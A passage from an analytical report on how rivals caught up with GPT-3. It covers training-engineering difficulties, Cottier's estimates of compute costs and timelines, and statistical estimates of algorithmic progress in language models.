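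Hugging Face reports similar problems. BLOOM's software had worked on fewer servers but froze when it first ran on all 48. The engineers fixed this by changing a debugging setting and splitting one part of the update into smaller groups. They found the two months before the run harder than the run, partly because they got the A100s only at the last moment and had to debug new software on them against a deadline.

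A rough comparison shows what all these faults cost together. OPT, GLM-130B and BLOOM needed similar amounts of arithmetic and used the same kind of chip. Dividing each model's useful arithmetic by what its chips could have done at peak speed over the whole run gives:

| Model | Chips | Length of run | Share of peak, stoppages included |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | 56 to 63 days | 19 to 21% |
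| GLM-130B | 768 | 58 days | 26% |
| BLOOM | 384 | about 105 days | 34% |

BLOOM's team got over 1.5 times as much useful work per chip-day as Meta did. Skill can't explain all of the difference, since a smaller cluster breaks down less often and spends less time communicating. The table leaves out the months that the BLOOM and GLM teams lost before their final runs.

### Know-how and published method

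Most of the fixes for diverging loss take only a sentence or two to describe, including using BF16, rescaling the word table's output, shrinking its gradients and calculating one step in 32 bits. A rival could have reproduced them from such a description, so they count as insight. Zeng and colleagues at Tsinghua trace the rescaling and the gradient shrinking to papers from 2021. But developers lacked public information about which fixes worked at 100 billion parameters. When the Tsinghua group surveyed earlier large models in December 2021, they found little public information about how developers had trained them or what had gone wrong.

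Finding a published remedy was not always enough, because there were several competing ones and many failed. One arrangement of the rescaling steps had stabilised a 4-billion-parameter image generator but did not keep GLM-130B's training from collapsing. Hugging Face calls training huge models in FP16 "a no-no", yet Meta and Tsinghua both managed it. OpenAI must have managed it too, since GPT-3 trained in half precision on V100s, which do not support BF16. By 2020, OpenAI had therefore solved, or at least got past, a problem that defeated the BLOOM team on a smaller model a year or more later. The GPT-3 paper mentions two precautions, capping updates and raising the learning rate gradually, but these became common practice and did not prevent the later failures.

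People carried some of this know-how from one project to another. The BLOOM account names six outsiders as the project's engineering foundation, and five of them had co-written the *ZeRO* paper or Nvidia's 2021 paper. One of the five, Olatunji Ruwase of Microsoft, wrote the BF16 software that BLOOM used. Microsoft's developers spent many weeks working on what the project needed. The BLOOM team had also heard the warning about FP16 from engineers at Microsoft and Nvidia who had just trained a 530-billion-parameter model. The tools were free to download, but teams that could talk to the people who wrote them had a large advantage.

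According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, the company released all its development notes, including the full 114-page logbook. Readers can learn from the logbook which interventions worked, but they still need judgement to recognise the same problem in a different run.

### Whether engineering was the constraint

The people who built these models often say that training a large model is a different kind of work from training a small one. Zeng and colleagues write that they had "significantly underestimated the technical difficulties" and that training a model of 100 billion parameters is quite unlike training one of 10 billion. Narayanan and colleagues credit their speed to innovation and careful engineering in several areas. The summary of a talk on OPT at @Scale, an engineering conference, lists the limits of transferring results from small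 experiments among its topics. These accounts support the view that money and chips were not enough, and that an organisation without experienced engineers could have wasted most of both.

The teams that kept these records had some reason to stress the difficulty of engineering, since overcoming it was their achievement. They also reported other shortages. The Tsinghua group could not find a sponsor for a full training run until 26 April 2022, and started training ten days after the offer. More chips in January would have led to more failed runs, but by late April the group was waiting mainly for chips.

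Public software is a stronger reason to doubt that engineering was the limit. Nvidia released its tensor-parallel code in 2019, after using it to train an 8.3-billion-parameter model on 512 V100s at about 23% of peak speed. Microsoft planned to release its ZeRO software in its DeepSpeed library by the end of May 2020, the month OpenAI announced GPT-3. ZeRO had run 100-billion-parameter models on 400 V100s at 38 trillion operations a second per chip. At that speed, training GPT-3 on 1,024 V100s would have taken about four months, allowing for the repeated arithmetic. By April 2021, Nvidia estimated that its open code could train GPT-3 in 34 days on A100s.

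From about the middle of 2020, a rich organisation could have split a model of GPT-3's size across many processors and run it without inventing its own methods. Microsoft and Nvidia had shown how fast such a model would run, but not that it would stay stable over 300 billion tokens of training. Meta and the BLOOM team used their software, and their training loss still diverged.

OpenAI reduced its difficulties by keeping essentially the same design for GPT-3 that it had used for GPT-1 in 2018, so the team could build on software it had already debugged. This could mean that engineering was manageable, because cautious choices avoided much of the trouble. It also suggests that engineers' time was scarce enough for a team to pass up possible improvements in method. Later teams could copy the design more easily than OpenAI's two years of experience with it. Meta took most of its settings from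 GPT-3 and Nvidia's code but still had to intervene repeatedly during training.

The dates suggest that engineering explains only part of the delay in following GPT-3. Tsinghua's GLM-130B took about seven months from the first meeting to the end of training, and the engineering for BLOOM took about fourteen, but the Tsinghua project began nineteen months after GPT-3 appeared. Starting in 2020 would have been harder, because tools were less mature and there were few A100s, and the group had spent part of those nineteen months on a different kind of large model. Even so, engineering seems to account for roughly a year of the delay at a capable organisation, and the rest came from deciding late or lacking chips. An organisation that couldn't recruit or borrow experienced people might never have finished.

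### Whether the difficulty has lasted

Chips still fail about as often as they did for BLOOM. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on some 16,000 newer chips and had 419 failures in 54 days, according to sam.onl, or about one every three hours. That is one failure per chip about every 2,100 days, compared with one every 1,400 to 2,800 days for BLOOM. But failures now waste much less time. Software handled 99% of the Llama 3 recoveries without much human help, and Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* puts the run's effective training time at over 90%, compared with a little over half for OPT.

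Instability has been harder to fix. In 2025 Marin, an open project, was training a 32-billion-parameter model when the loss jumped and did not come back down. Its engineers skipped the step where the jump happened, then tried a different update rule, but neither worked. They finally added QK norm, a rescaling step that stops the scores for comparing tokens from growing too large. These are the same scores that had exceeded FP16's range in GLM-130B. Other developers already used QK norm, and the Marin team admitted to having been "too proud, too foolish to try" it earlier. They had left it out because trial runs at 22 and 70 billion parameters had gone smoothly.

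Faster number formats also bring back training instability. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, a paper from Harvard's Kempner Institute, tested formats that use about 8 bits per number. Training eventually became unstable with every combination, especially in larger models that trained for longer. The gradients usually grew out of control before the loss jumped, the same warning sign the Tsinghua group had learned to watch for.

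More of the know-how is now available to newcomers. *Pretraining LLMs*, an August 2026 lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, is for people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a language model on one. It gives practical rules from training runs on the laboratory's machines, and it still covers hardware failures, checkpoints and automatic restarts.

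## Which organisations could match GPT-3, and when

When OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, every other developer learned at the same time that the approach worked, but their resources differed greatly. Google and DeepMind had chips, money and experienced staff. University groups had few chips, and EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, had no funding. How long each took to build a comparable model is evidence about what it had lacked. This evidence is hard to interpret because the developers also had different aims and some kept their models secret for months.

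### Nine cases

Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities is the most detailed attempt to use this evidence. Cottier examined nine models closely, including GPT-3, and surveyed others more briefly. Seven of the nine are "GPT-3-like", meaning they use every parameter for every token, learned by predicting the next token, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's compute. The other two, PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, were clearly weaker. In a companion post, *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, he also requires enough training text to roughly follow the known scaling laws, and concedes that compute is a flawed measure of ability because a developer can waste any amount of it.

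The research took about 500 hours. Besides published papers, Cottier drew on interviews or emails with about 30 people, around 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He warns that many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on evidence, and that his estimates often span a factor of ten. The data on individual models can also be poor. For HyperClova, a Korean model, one public database gives a training compute of 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is too little to qualify. Applying the 6ND formula to the size and token count its developer announced gives 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice GPT-3's.

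These are Cottier's judgements for the main models, in order of when training ended:

| Training ended | Model | Developer | Parameters | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | Better |
| About May 2021 | HyperClova | Naver, a Korean internet company | 204 billion | Possibly as good |
| About June 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up | 178 billion | Similar |
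| About July 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | Better |
| About July 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, a Chinese technology company | 245 billion | Probably as good |
| About September 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | 260 billion | Probably as good |
| About November 2021 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion | Better |
| January 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | Similar |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience, an open collaboration | 176 billion | Similar |
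| August 2022 (announced) | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | 130 billion | Better |

Rethink Priorities counts 7 months from the GPT-3 paper until DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, and 23 months until Meta had copied GPT-3 with OPT-175B. The first figure runs to the end of training, but the second runs to publication; Meta had finished training after about 20 months. DeepMind said nothing publicly about Gopher until December 2021, 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had also held its own paper back. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, which would put DeepMind 14 months behind in building such a model.

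Only Meta and EleutherAI openly set out to copy GPT-3. The others built something larger, or in another language, partly because researchers get more credit for a new result than for repeating an old one. Meta's success is doubtful. Cottier counted its OPT-175B as a match because it was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 shared tests, but in January 2023 he added a note that both OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. If so, nobody who tried to copy GPT-3 managed it in two years. Meta had the published design, the chips and GPT-3's settings, so the shortfall suggests that GPT-3's quality depended partly on know-how or a careful choice of text not described in the paper.

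### What catching up cost

Cottier's estimates for the original and for Meta's copy, with his 90% intervals, are:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Compute for the whole project | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

He assumed that a whole project uses about three times the compute of its final run, with a range of two to five, based partly on intuition and partly on one expert's opinion. EleutherAI used only about one and a half times the compute of its final run, which one of its leading contributors put down to earlier practice and some luck.

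Most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from better chips and better use of them. Meta's A100s had a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second and OpenAI's V100s 125 trillion, yet by 2022 the two cost about the same to rent. Meta also reported reaching 47% of peak speed, against 21% for GPT-3. Together these give

(312 ÷ 125) × (47 ÷ 21) ≈ 5.6.

The figure for OPT-175B is probably too low, though. Cottier allowed 33 days for training, but the run took 56 or 63 days including interruptions. At the same cost per day, the run would have cost $2.9 million to $3.2 million, which is above the top of his range. Copying GPT-3 still cost about a quarter as much as making it.

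Cottier also worked out how far experience could stand in for money. His formula for a project's compute budget is

budget = K × Q × p × d ÷ U.

Q is the arithmetic in the final run and p is the list price per operation for renting A100s running at full speed. The developer really pays a fraction d of the list price, its software reaches a share U of peak speed, and the whole project uses K times the compute of the final run. For GPT-3's arithmetic, Q × p was about $816,000 at 2022 prices. With values that he thought plausible, the budgets are:

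| | K | d | U | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with its own chips | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | $1.0 million |
| Small team renting chips | 5 | 0.63 | 0.3 | $8.6 million |

Experience lowers K and raises U, making a fourfold difference here, and owning the chips makes a twofold difference. Cottier was 70% confident that the model was broadly right, to within a factor of two.

Salaries and training text cost much less than compute. By one estimate, salaries for an average project came to $1.7 million ($380,000 to $3.9 million), about a sixteenth of its compute cost. Producing the unfiltered text for GPT-3 would have cost about $660,000 ($270,000 to $1.3 million).

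### Developers with little compute

Cottier concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle for most developers, followed by finding people with the right expertise. Every developer of a GPT-3-like model had needed about $1–10 million for compute. He was 85% confident that no university, government laboratory, independent group or very small company had built one alone in the two years after GPT-3.

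A shortage of compute would explain that pattern, but a shortage of engineers would explain it almost as well, because the companies with the chips also employed the engineers. One researcher who trained large models told Cottier that the main bottleneck for universities was hiring people to write the code for training across many machines, which isn't the kind of work that earns a PhD. A group with capable people and no chips would help separate the two explanations.

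EleutherAI comes closest. It began with free access to Google's TPU chips through a scheme for researchers, but this was not enough. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing start-up, then lent it graphics processors for free in return for learning what hardware such training requires. In February 2022 the collective released GPT-NeoX-20B, with about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. Sid Black, its main contributor, told Cottier that the group could probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more processors, and later put the chance that it had the necessary skill at 40–50%. Cottier thought this too optimistic because the group had never faced the problems that arise at GPT-3's size. The trouble that Meta and Tsinghua had with diverging losses supports his view.

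Another objection, which has some merit, is that EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters partly by choice. Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, also worked on BLOOM, so people who wanted a large open model could join that project instead. A month after GPT-NeoX-20B came out, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper removed most of the reason to build a model with 175 billion parameters.

The Chinchilla paper also changes how the shortage of compute looks. One of its formulas predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

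loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28.

For GPT-3 the loss comes to 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00. Having too few parameters adds 0.06 and having too little text adds 0.25, so the shortage of text hurt GPT-3 about four times as much as the shortage of parameters. Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, would reach the same loss with 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used.

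He gives two figures for GPT-NeoX-20B's compute, 5.0 × 10²² and 9.3 × 10²² FLOP. On those figures, EleutherAI had between half and nine tenths of the compute it would have needed to reach GPT-3's loss if it had known the better scaling rule and had enough text. Gathering over a trillion clean tokens would have been a lot of work for volunteers, and equal loss doesn't guarantee equal abilities. Even so, much of EleutherAI's compute shortage came from not knowing the better rule, which nobody outside DeepMind knew at the time.

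BigScience got its compute from two French state research agencies, which gave it time on the Jean Zay supercomputer worth about €3 million. In China, the government-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory provided computing for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, and Zhipu.AI, a start-up, paid for the computing for GLM-130B. Groups that could not train a large model until a sponsor appeared were short of compute. But some of the sponsors had owned machines or money for years without offering them for this purpose, because they had no reason to think that a large language model deserved the grant. Cottier's ranking for Rethink Priorities of what helped most is consistent with this. It puts publicity about GPT-3's abilities first, ahead of sponsored compute and open software.

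PanGu-α is harder to interpret. Huawei, Peking University and their partners built it by about October 2020, only five months after the GPT-3 paper, and with 207 billion parameters it was larger than GPT-3. But they trained it on about 40 billion tokens, so

6 × (2.07 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP,

a sixth of GPT-3's compute. They had evidently solved the problem of running a network that big. Cottier could not tell whether they then ran out of time, ran out of money or hit a fault they couldn't fix, and gave the three explanations roughly equal weight.

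The case of AI21 Labs makes it harder to argue that compute explains most of the delay. The company had raised a reported $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo, and it matched GPT-3 about a year after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier guesses that thousands of companies had enough money to do the same. Almost none of them tried. A shortage of compute explains why volunteers and universities fell behind, but it can't explain why so few richer organisations made an attempt.

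The ranking of compute above expertise also depends heavily on the assumed cost of expertise. Ten engineers on $150,000 a year cost $750,000 for a six-month project. Cottier points out that the best people may want a contract of a year or two, which raises the cost to between $1.5 million and $3 million, about what Meta's final run cost. Even $150,000 may be far too low, since Gwern described researchers and engineers in the field as commanding salaries in the millions. Ten people at $1 million a year for two years would cost $20 million, more than three times the estimate for all of Meta's compute. Some organisations could not have hired them at any salary they were allowed to pay. Cottier found no government laboratory directly involved in any of his cases, and guesses that this was partly because such laboratories struggle to attract the right staff.

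### What Google and DeepMind lacked

Google and DeepMind had the chips, engineers and text needed to match GPT-3, so Rethink Priorities attributes their delay to a lack of conviction and of knowledge about scaling.

Gwern had argued much the same in 2020, with a separate explanation for each laboratory. In Gwern's view, DeepMind expected to reach human-level AI by working out the brain's abilities one module at a time. It would spend heavily once it had an algorithm that clearly scaled, as it had with AlphaZero, but saw no need to gamble on a simple method before then. Its funding from Google was secure, so it could be patient. Google Brain was too practical. It would train huge models that, unlike GPT-3, used only some of their parameters for each token, because it could expect to use them in Google Translate. OpenAI could not have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little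 to lose by betting on scale. Gwern thought "no amount of money or GPUs can ever cure" the rivals' lack of belief in scaling.

Gwern's evidence was largely that, by 26 October 2020, five months after GPT-3, nobody else had published a dense model larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. But DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December of that year, so its staff must have been preparing the run by then. Outsiders could not tell from the lack of published models whether a laboratory doubted scaling or was pursuing it quietly.

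Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, well before the GPT-3 paper. The purpose was research on aligning AI with human wishes. He said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" to the work already under way. But Irving had come from OpenAI, so DeepMind's early start may have owed something to beliefs he brought from there.

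Google's record before GPT-3 fits Gwern's description less well. In October 2019 it released T5, a Transformer with 11 billion parameters, seven times as many as GPT-2, and its developers concluded that its size was an important reason for its improved results. In January 2020 Google announced Meena, a chatbot that took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. That is over a third of GPT-3's training compute, and enough to pass Cottier's threshold four months before GPT-3 appeared. Cottier's survey probably omits Meena because he excluded models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, assuming they would fall short of the threshold.

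So Google was willing to spend that much compute on a language model. What it did with the compute was very different. Meena had only 2.6 billion parameters. Turning the 6ND formula round gives the number of tokens it read:

(1.1 × 10²³) ÷ (6 × 2.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 7 × 10¹² tokens,

or 7 trillion, over twenty times as many as GPT-3. To reach such a number, the program must have gone through its collection of conversations many times over. The rule that Kaplan and colleagues published the same month would have recommended a model with roughly 140 to 230 billion parameters for that compute. Even Chinchilla's rule recommends about 30 billion. A small model is cheaper to run, which matters for a chatbot that may have to answer millions of people, so Google's choice was sensible if a product was the aim. It was a poor way to find out what a very large model could do.

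T5 and Meena may even have discouraged further scaling. They were among the results that led Gwern to expect the curves to bend before 100 billion parameters. Google's researchers knew those results at least as well as Gwern did, so their doubts in early 2020 may have come from their own experiments rather than from timidity.

### Conviction inside a large company

Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told Cottier that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources to do it even before OpenAI", but that she couldn't tell whether it would have been a priority. David Luan worked at OpenAI and then Google before co-founding the start-up Adept. Summify's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a machine-made summary of an interview with him, attributes the failure to how Google allocated resources, citing a system called the Brain Credit Marketplace.

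The name suggests that researchers at Google Brain used credits to obtain chips. If a hundred researchers had equal credits, one who wanted to train a model using 30% of the chips for several months would have to persuade about thirty colleagues to put their own work aside. If managers assigned the chips, she would only have to persuade one manager. If Google worked like this, it could have had plenty of chips and plenty of people who believed in scaling, but no easy way for those people to get enough chips for a large model. Irving's phrase about an organisational push describes a similar problem at DeepMind. There is little evidence from Google, though, and Meena shows that a team there could get a very large share of compute when it had an obvious product in mind.

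Google and DeepMind were also slow to learn from each other, despite having the same owner. Google finished training PaLM in about November 2021 and published it in April 2022. According to Chinchilla's rule, which DeepMind published in March 2022, Google would have used the compute better by training a much smaller model on more text.

Caution about releasing products is another possible explanation. In May 2022 Gwern predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. That fear would help explain why Google announced Meena but didn't release it. It is a weaker explanation for why Google had not trained something like GPT-3, since the company was evidently prepared to train models it would not release. Caution could still have mattered indirectly, because a manager who expects a model to stay in the laboratory has less reason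 to pay for a bigger one.

### How early GPT-3 came

If GPT-3 had appeared when the field was about to produce such a model anyway, its rivals' lack of conviction would have cost them little. Cottier therefore estimated when people in the field would have expected it. He combined three estimates, two of them from the historical trend in training compute:

| Basis | Expected date | Months after GPT-3 appeared | Weight |
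|---|---|---|---|
| When the average notable system would use GPT-3's compute | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| When systems ten times above the average would use it | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| A remark by one researcher who had trained large language models | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months,

with a 90% interval from 5 to 17 months. This says that GPT-3 came about a year early.

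The calculation is fragile. Cottier's final interval excludes both the estimate he trusts most, two months, and the highest, 25 months. He admits that the interval should be wider because the two trend estimates use the same data, and that the average system is the wrong comparison for GPT-3, since the question is when the most expensive system would match it. Without the estimate based on the average system, the overall average falls from 11 months to about 5. The researcher's figure comes from an off-hand comment that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories towards larger models about a year sooner, which isn't quite a statement about when anyone expected a model like GPT-3.

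In January 2020, Google's Meena used about 11 times as much compute as the average trend, so it stood out almost as much as GPT-3 did four months later. Google's 2016 translation system had used about 350 times the trend. GPT-3's compute was hardly exceptional compared with what Google had already used on single models. GPT-3 was new because OpenAI used so much compute on a very large general model of text, with no particular product in mind.

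Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He based this on the 11-month estimate, the excitement after GPT-3's release and comments from three people. He reuses the six-month figure to estimate how long another developer would have taken to discover something like GPT-3 or its scaling laws if OpenAI had published neither, so the two estimates aren't independent evidence for each other.

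Taken literally, the estimate means that DeepMind would have finished Gopher in about June 2021 without GPT-3. If so, a lack of conviction was the binding constraint at DeepMind in 2020, but it delayed the company by months rather than years. It was presumably a greater obstacle in 2018 or 2019, before Irving arrived and before anyone there was working on large language models.

### What the demonstration changed

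Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the most important secret about the atomic bomb was that it could be built, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is "already some 50% of his way toward that answer." Wiener expected that others anywhere in the world would then need only a few years. GPT-3 followed this pattern closely. By August 2022, developers in Britain, South Korea, Israel, the United States, China and France had together produced about a dozen models that met Cottier's definition.

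The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI published GPT-3's design and settings as well as the fact that it worked. Cottier's estimates suggest that these details helped rather little, with knowledge of all the settings of such a model saving about 8% of the compute needed to replicate it (1% to 20%). He thinks copying GPT-3's settings saved EleutherAI about a month, and the lack of public training code delayed Meta by about two weeks. These effects are small compared with the six months for DeepMind and Google, so knowing that GPT-3 worked was more valuable than knowing the details, at least to organisations that already had good engineers. All these numbers are one person's guesses, so the ranking of the effects is more believable than their sizes.

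The GPT-3 paper alone did not excite most people. Cottier dates the large rise in excitement to the weeks when people with access to the model began posting its output on Twitter. OpenAI had deliberately written the paper to avoid attracting attention, with a long discussion of the model's weaknesses.

Many organisations remained uninterested long after GPT-3 had been shown to work. Meta had the money and the researchers to build a similar model, but in 2020 Gwern dismissed its AI laboratory as uninterested. Cottier estimates that the OPT-175B project took 78 days from start to finished model, about a ninth of the 23 months between the GPT-3 and OPT-175B papers. Better software arrived in April 2021 and A100s became easier to get, so a project begun in the summer of 2020 would have been slower and more expensive. But Meta began training at least six months after that software was released,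 and the estimated $6 million compute bill was small for a company of its size. Meta seems more like Google than EleutherAI, because it could have built the model sooner if its managers had wanted to. This suggests that Cottier's finding about Google and DeepMind applies to at least one other rich company.

GPT-3's example helped poorer groups only indirectly. EleutherAI's members were already convinced that large language models were worth building, but they needed processors. The example helped persuade people who had processors that such a model was worth supporting, and the groups had to wait for those people. This is probably why the open models came last.

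The same thing happened with products. GPT-3 led the large laboratories to train big models, and by May 2022 Gwern could list several from DeepMind and Google, but the public could not use most of them. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a version of its model that people could talk to on a web page. Gwern later called the forecast about timid companies "the most important wrong prediction" in the 2022 essay, because ChatGPT's popularity alarmed the large companies into releasing their own. When Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind and told the combined laboratory to concentrate on a competitor, it had already had a model better than GPT-3 for about a year.

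## Statistical estimates across many models, and surveys of researchers

Cottier had only nine main models to compare, so his conclusions depended heavily on how he judged each one. Other researchers have collected published results for hundreds of models and fitted a formula to them. The formula divides past improvement into a part that came from more computation and a remainder, which they usually label "algorithms". Others have used surveys to ask AI researchers directly what mattered.

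### The compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare better methods with bigger computers by measuring the benefit of both in compute. An improvement's *compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a gain of 2 means the improved method reaches the same loss with half the compute.

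Suppose an old network design needs 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a loss of 3.0 and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, a gain of 3. If a laboratory adopts the new design and also uses ten times as much compute, its *effective compute* rises 30-fold, because it would have needed 30 times its original compute to do as well with the old design.

*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the estimated gain can depend on where the comparison starts. One can ask how much more compute the old methods need to match a new model, or how much less the new methods need to match an old one. If a new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 in small runs and 10 in large ones, the first comparison gives 10 for a large new model, and the second gives 3 for a small old one.

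### One formula for 231 models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The analysis required each model's date, number of parameters, amount of training text and perplexity on one of three standard test sets, which they had for 231 models. To stop a few papers from dominating the result, they used at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 more.

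They started from the Chinchilla formula and added calendar time:

loss = A/(N × e^(gt))^α + B/(D × e^(ht))^β.

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and t is the time in years. The rates g and h measure how much more a later model gets out of each parameter and each token. A 2020 model therefore counts as if it were larger and trained on more tokens than a 2015 model with the same N and D. The researchers left out Chinchilla's floor, the loss that no model can beat, because their data were too noisy to estimate it. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted the performance of models they had left out of the fit.

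Their estimates imply a g of about 0.06 and an h of about 0.90. In one year, a parameter comes to count for 1.06 times as much and a token for 2.46 times as much. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the yearly gain is

1.06 × 2.46 ≈ 2.6,

which halves the compute required every 8.7 months. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data, the median was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3.

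Nearly all of this gain is on the text side, but neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. A high estimate for one comes with a low estimate for the other, so the data support the combined figure much better than the split.

Extending the combined rate from 2014 to 2023 gives the study's most quoted number, a 22,000-fold reduction in required compute. This number is very sensitive to small changes in the rate. Over ten years, halving every 14.3 months reduces required compute about 340-fold, while halving every 4.5 months reduces it about 107 million-fold. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and say they never observed a gain even half as large between actual models. Gundlach and colleagues measured far smaller gains when they retrained models at small scale.

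### The share that goes to compute

Over the same years, training compute grew about a million-fold. Multiplying this by 22,000 gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. Physical compute accounts for 58% of that rise on a logarithmic scale.

Ho and colleagues also divided the credit in a second way, by averaging over the orders in which the factors could have arrived (the results are called Shapley values). Grouping their four factors into two gives:

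| From | To | More parameters and text | Better use of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that 60–95% of performance gains came from scale and 5–40% from algorithms. By these estimates, size accounts for most of the difference in performance between GPT-3 and the models of 2016 and 2018.

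However, the formula uses the same exponents for all network designs, which amounts to assuming that LSTMs would have kept improving with scale as fast as Transformers did. If LSTMs would have levelled off, much of the improvement that the table attributes to scale was due to scale and the Transformer together, because the Transformer made scaling worthwhile. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

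They also estimated the Transformer's own compute-equivalent gain at 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of progress at their average rate. Because of the shared exponents, the estimate hardly changes with the size of the run, from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵. They cite an earlier comparison on a translation task that found a gain of 61 over a design from 2014. When they removed the Transformers from their data, the halving time was 8.8 months, but the interval was so wide that the result was no longer statistically significant. The remaining models are therefore too few or too varied to show how quickly other methods were improving.

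The Chinchilla rule for dividing a compute budget, which is a form of scaling knowledge, also has a compute-equivalent gain, which they calculate as 1.75 for a model on the scale of GPT-2 and 4 for one on the scale of PaLM. So the mistake in the earlier rule had little effect when OpenAI's researchers made it, and a larger effect as models grew.

### How the estimate could be wrong

The formula assigns the same quality of method to every model published on the same date, whether it came from Google or a student. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can bias the result in either direction.

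If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most text, their models do well for both reasons. The formula accounts only for the amount of text and attributes the whole advantage to it, so it overestimates the value of text and underestimates progress in methods. The opposite happens if good methods let a laboratory compete with less text. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate of improvement in methods was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between method quality and amount of text was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

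Nobody knows which way the correlation runs, but one comparison suggests that Ho and colleagues overstated progress. The rate h is a ratio, with the yearly improvement on top and the exponent for text underneath. Ho and colleagues' exponent is 0.04. Experiments that hold the method fixed put it at around 0.37, according to Whitfill, who uses a later reanalysis of DeepMind's data (the original Chinchilla formula has 0.28). If the higher exponent is right and the top of the ratio stays the same, then

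h = 0.036 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.10 instead of 0.90.

Progress on the text side would be about nine times slower, and halving the text required would take seven years instead of nine months.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and a factor of nine is probably too high. The exponent of 0.37 describes only the part of the loss above the floor, while Ho and colleagues' preferred formula has no floor, and leaving out the floor tends to make exponents smaller. Kaplan and colleagues' law for text also has no floor, and its exponent is 0.095. With that exponent, the overstatement would be a factor of 2.4. But Ho and colleagues report that versions with a floor gave them similar exponents, so the missing floor can't be the full explanation. They suspect the range of their data instead, since most of their models fall in a range of compute where quite different scaling laws look alike.

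A simpler method, which avoids the formula, is to choose a level of performance and measure how the compute needed to reach it falls over the years. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, compared with 6.9 months for Gopher and 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, Nvidia's 2019 model. The choice of target matters even more in image recognition, where Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that estimates varied about tenfold with the benchmark and the threshold. Methods look unimportant when a bigger version of an early model soon reaches the threshold. They appear to account for nearly all the progress when no realistic amount of compute would get an early model there.

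A 2026 review for Epoch AI by one of the study's authors found that published estimates of progress in language models ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error bars. The threshold method had occasionally produced rates as absurd as 30,000-fold when there were very few data points. The review accepts Whitfill's objection as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but still concludes that progress of several-fold a year is likely, because different approaches agree on that much. As a check, it compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same compute to train, but the newer model does much better on a standard test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. However, this gain is measured on test questions, and developers can choose training text that resembles them.

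### The same question after 2022

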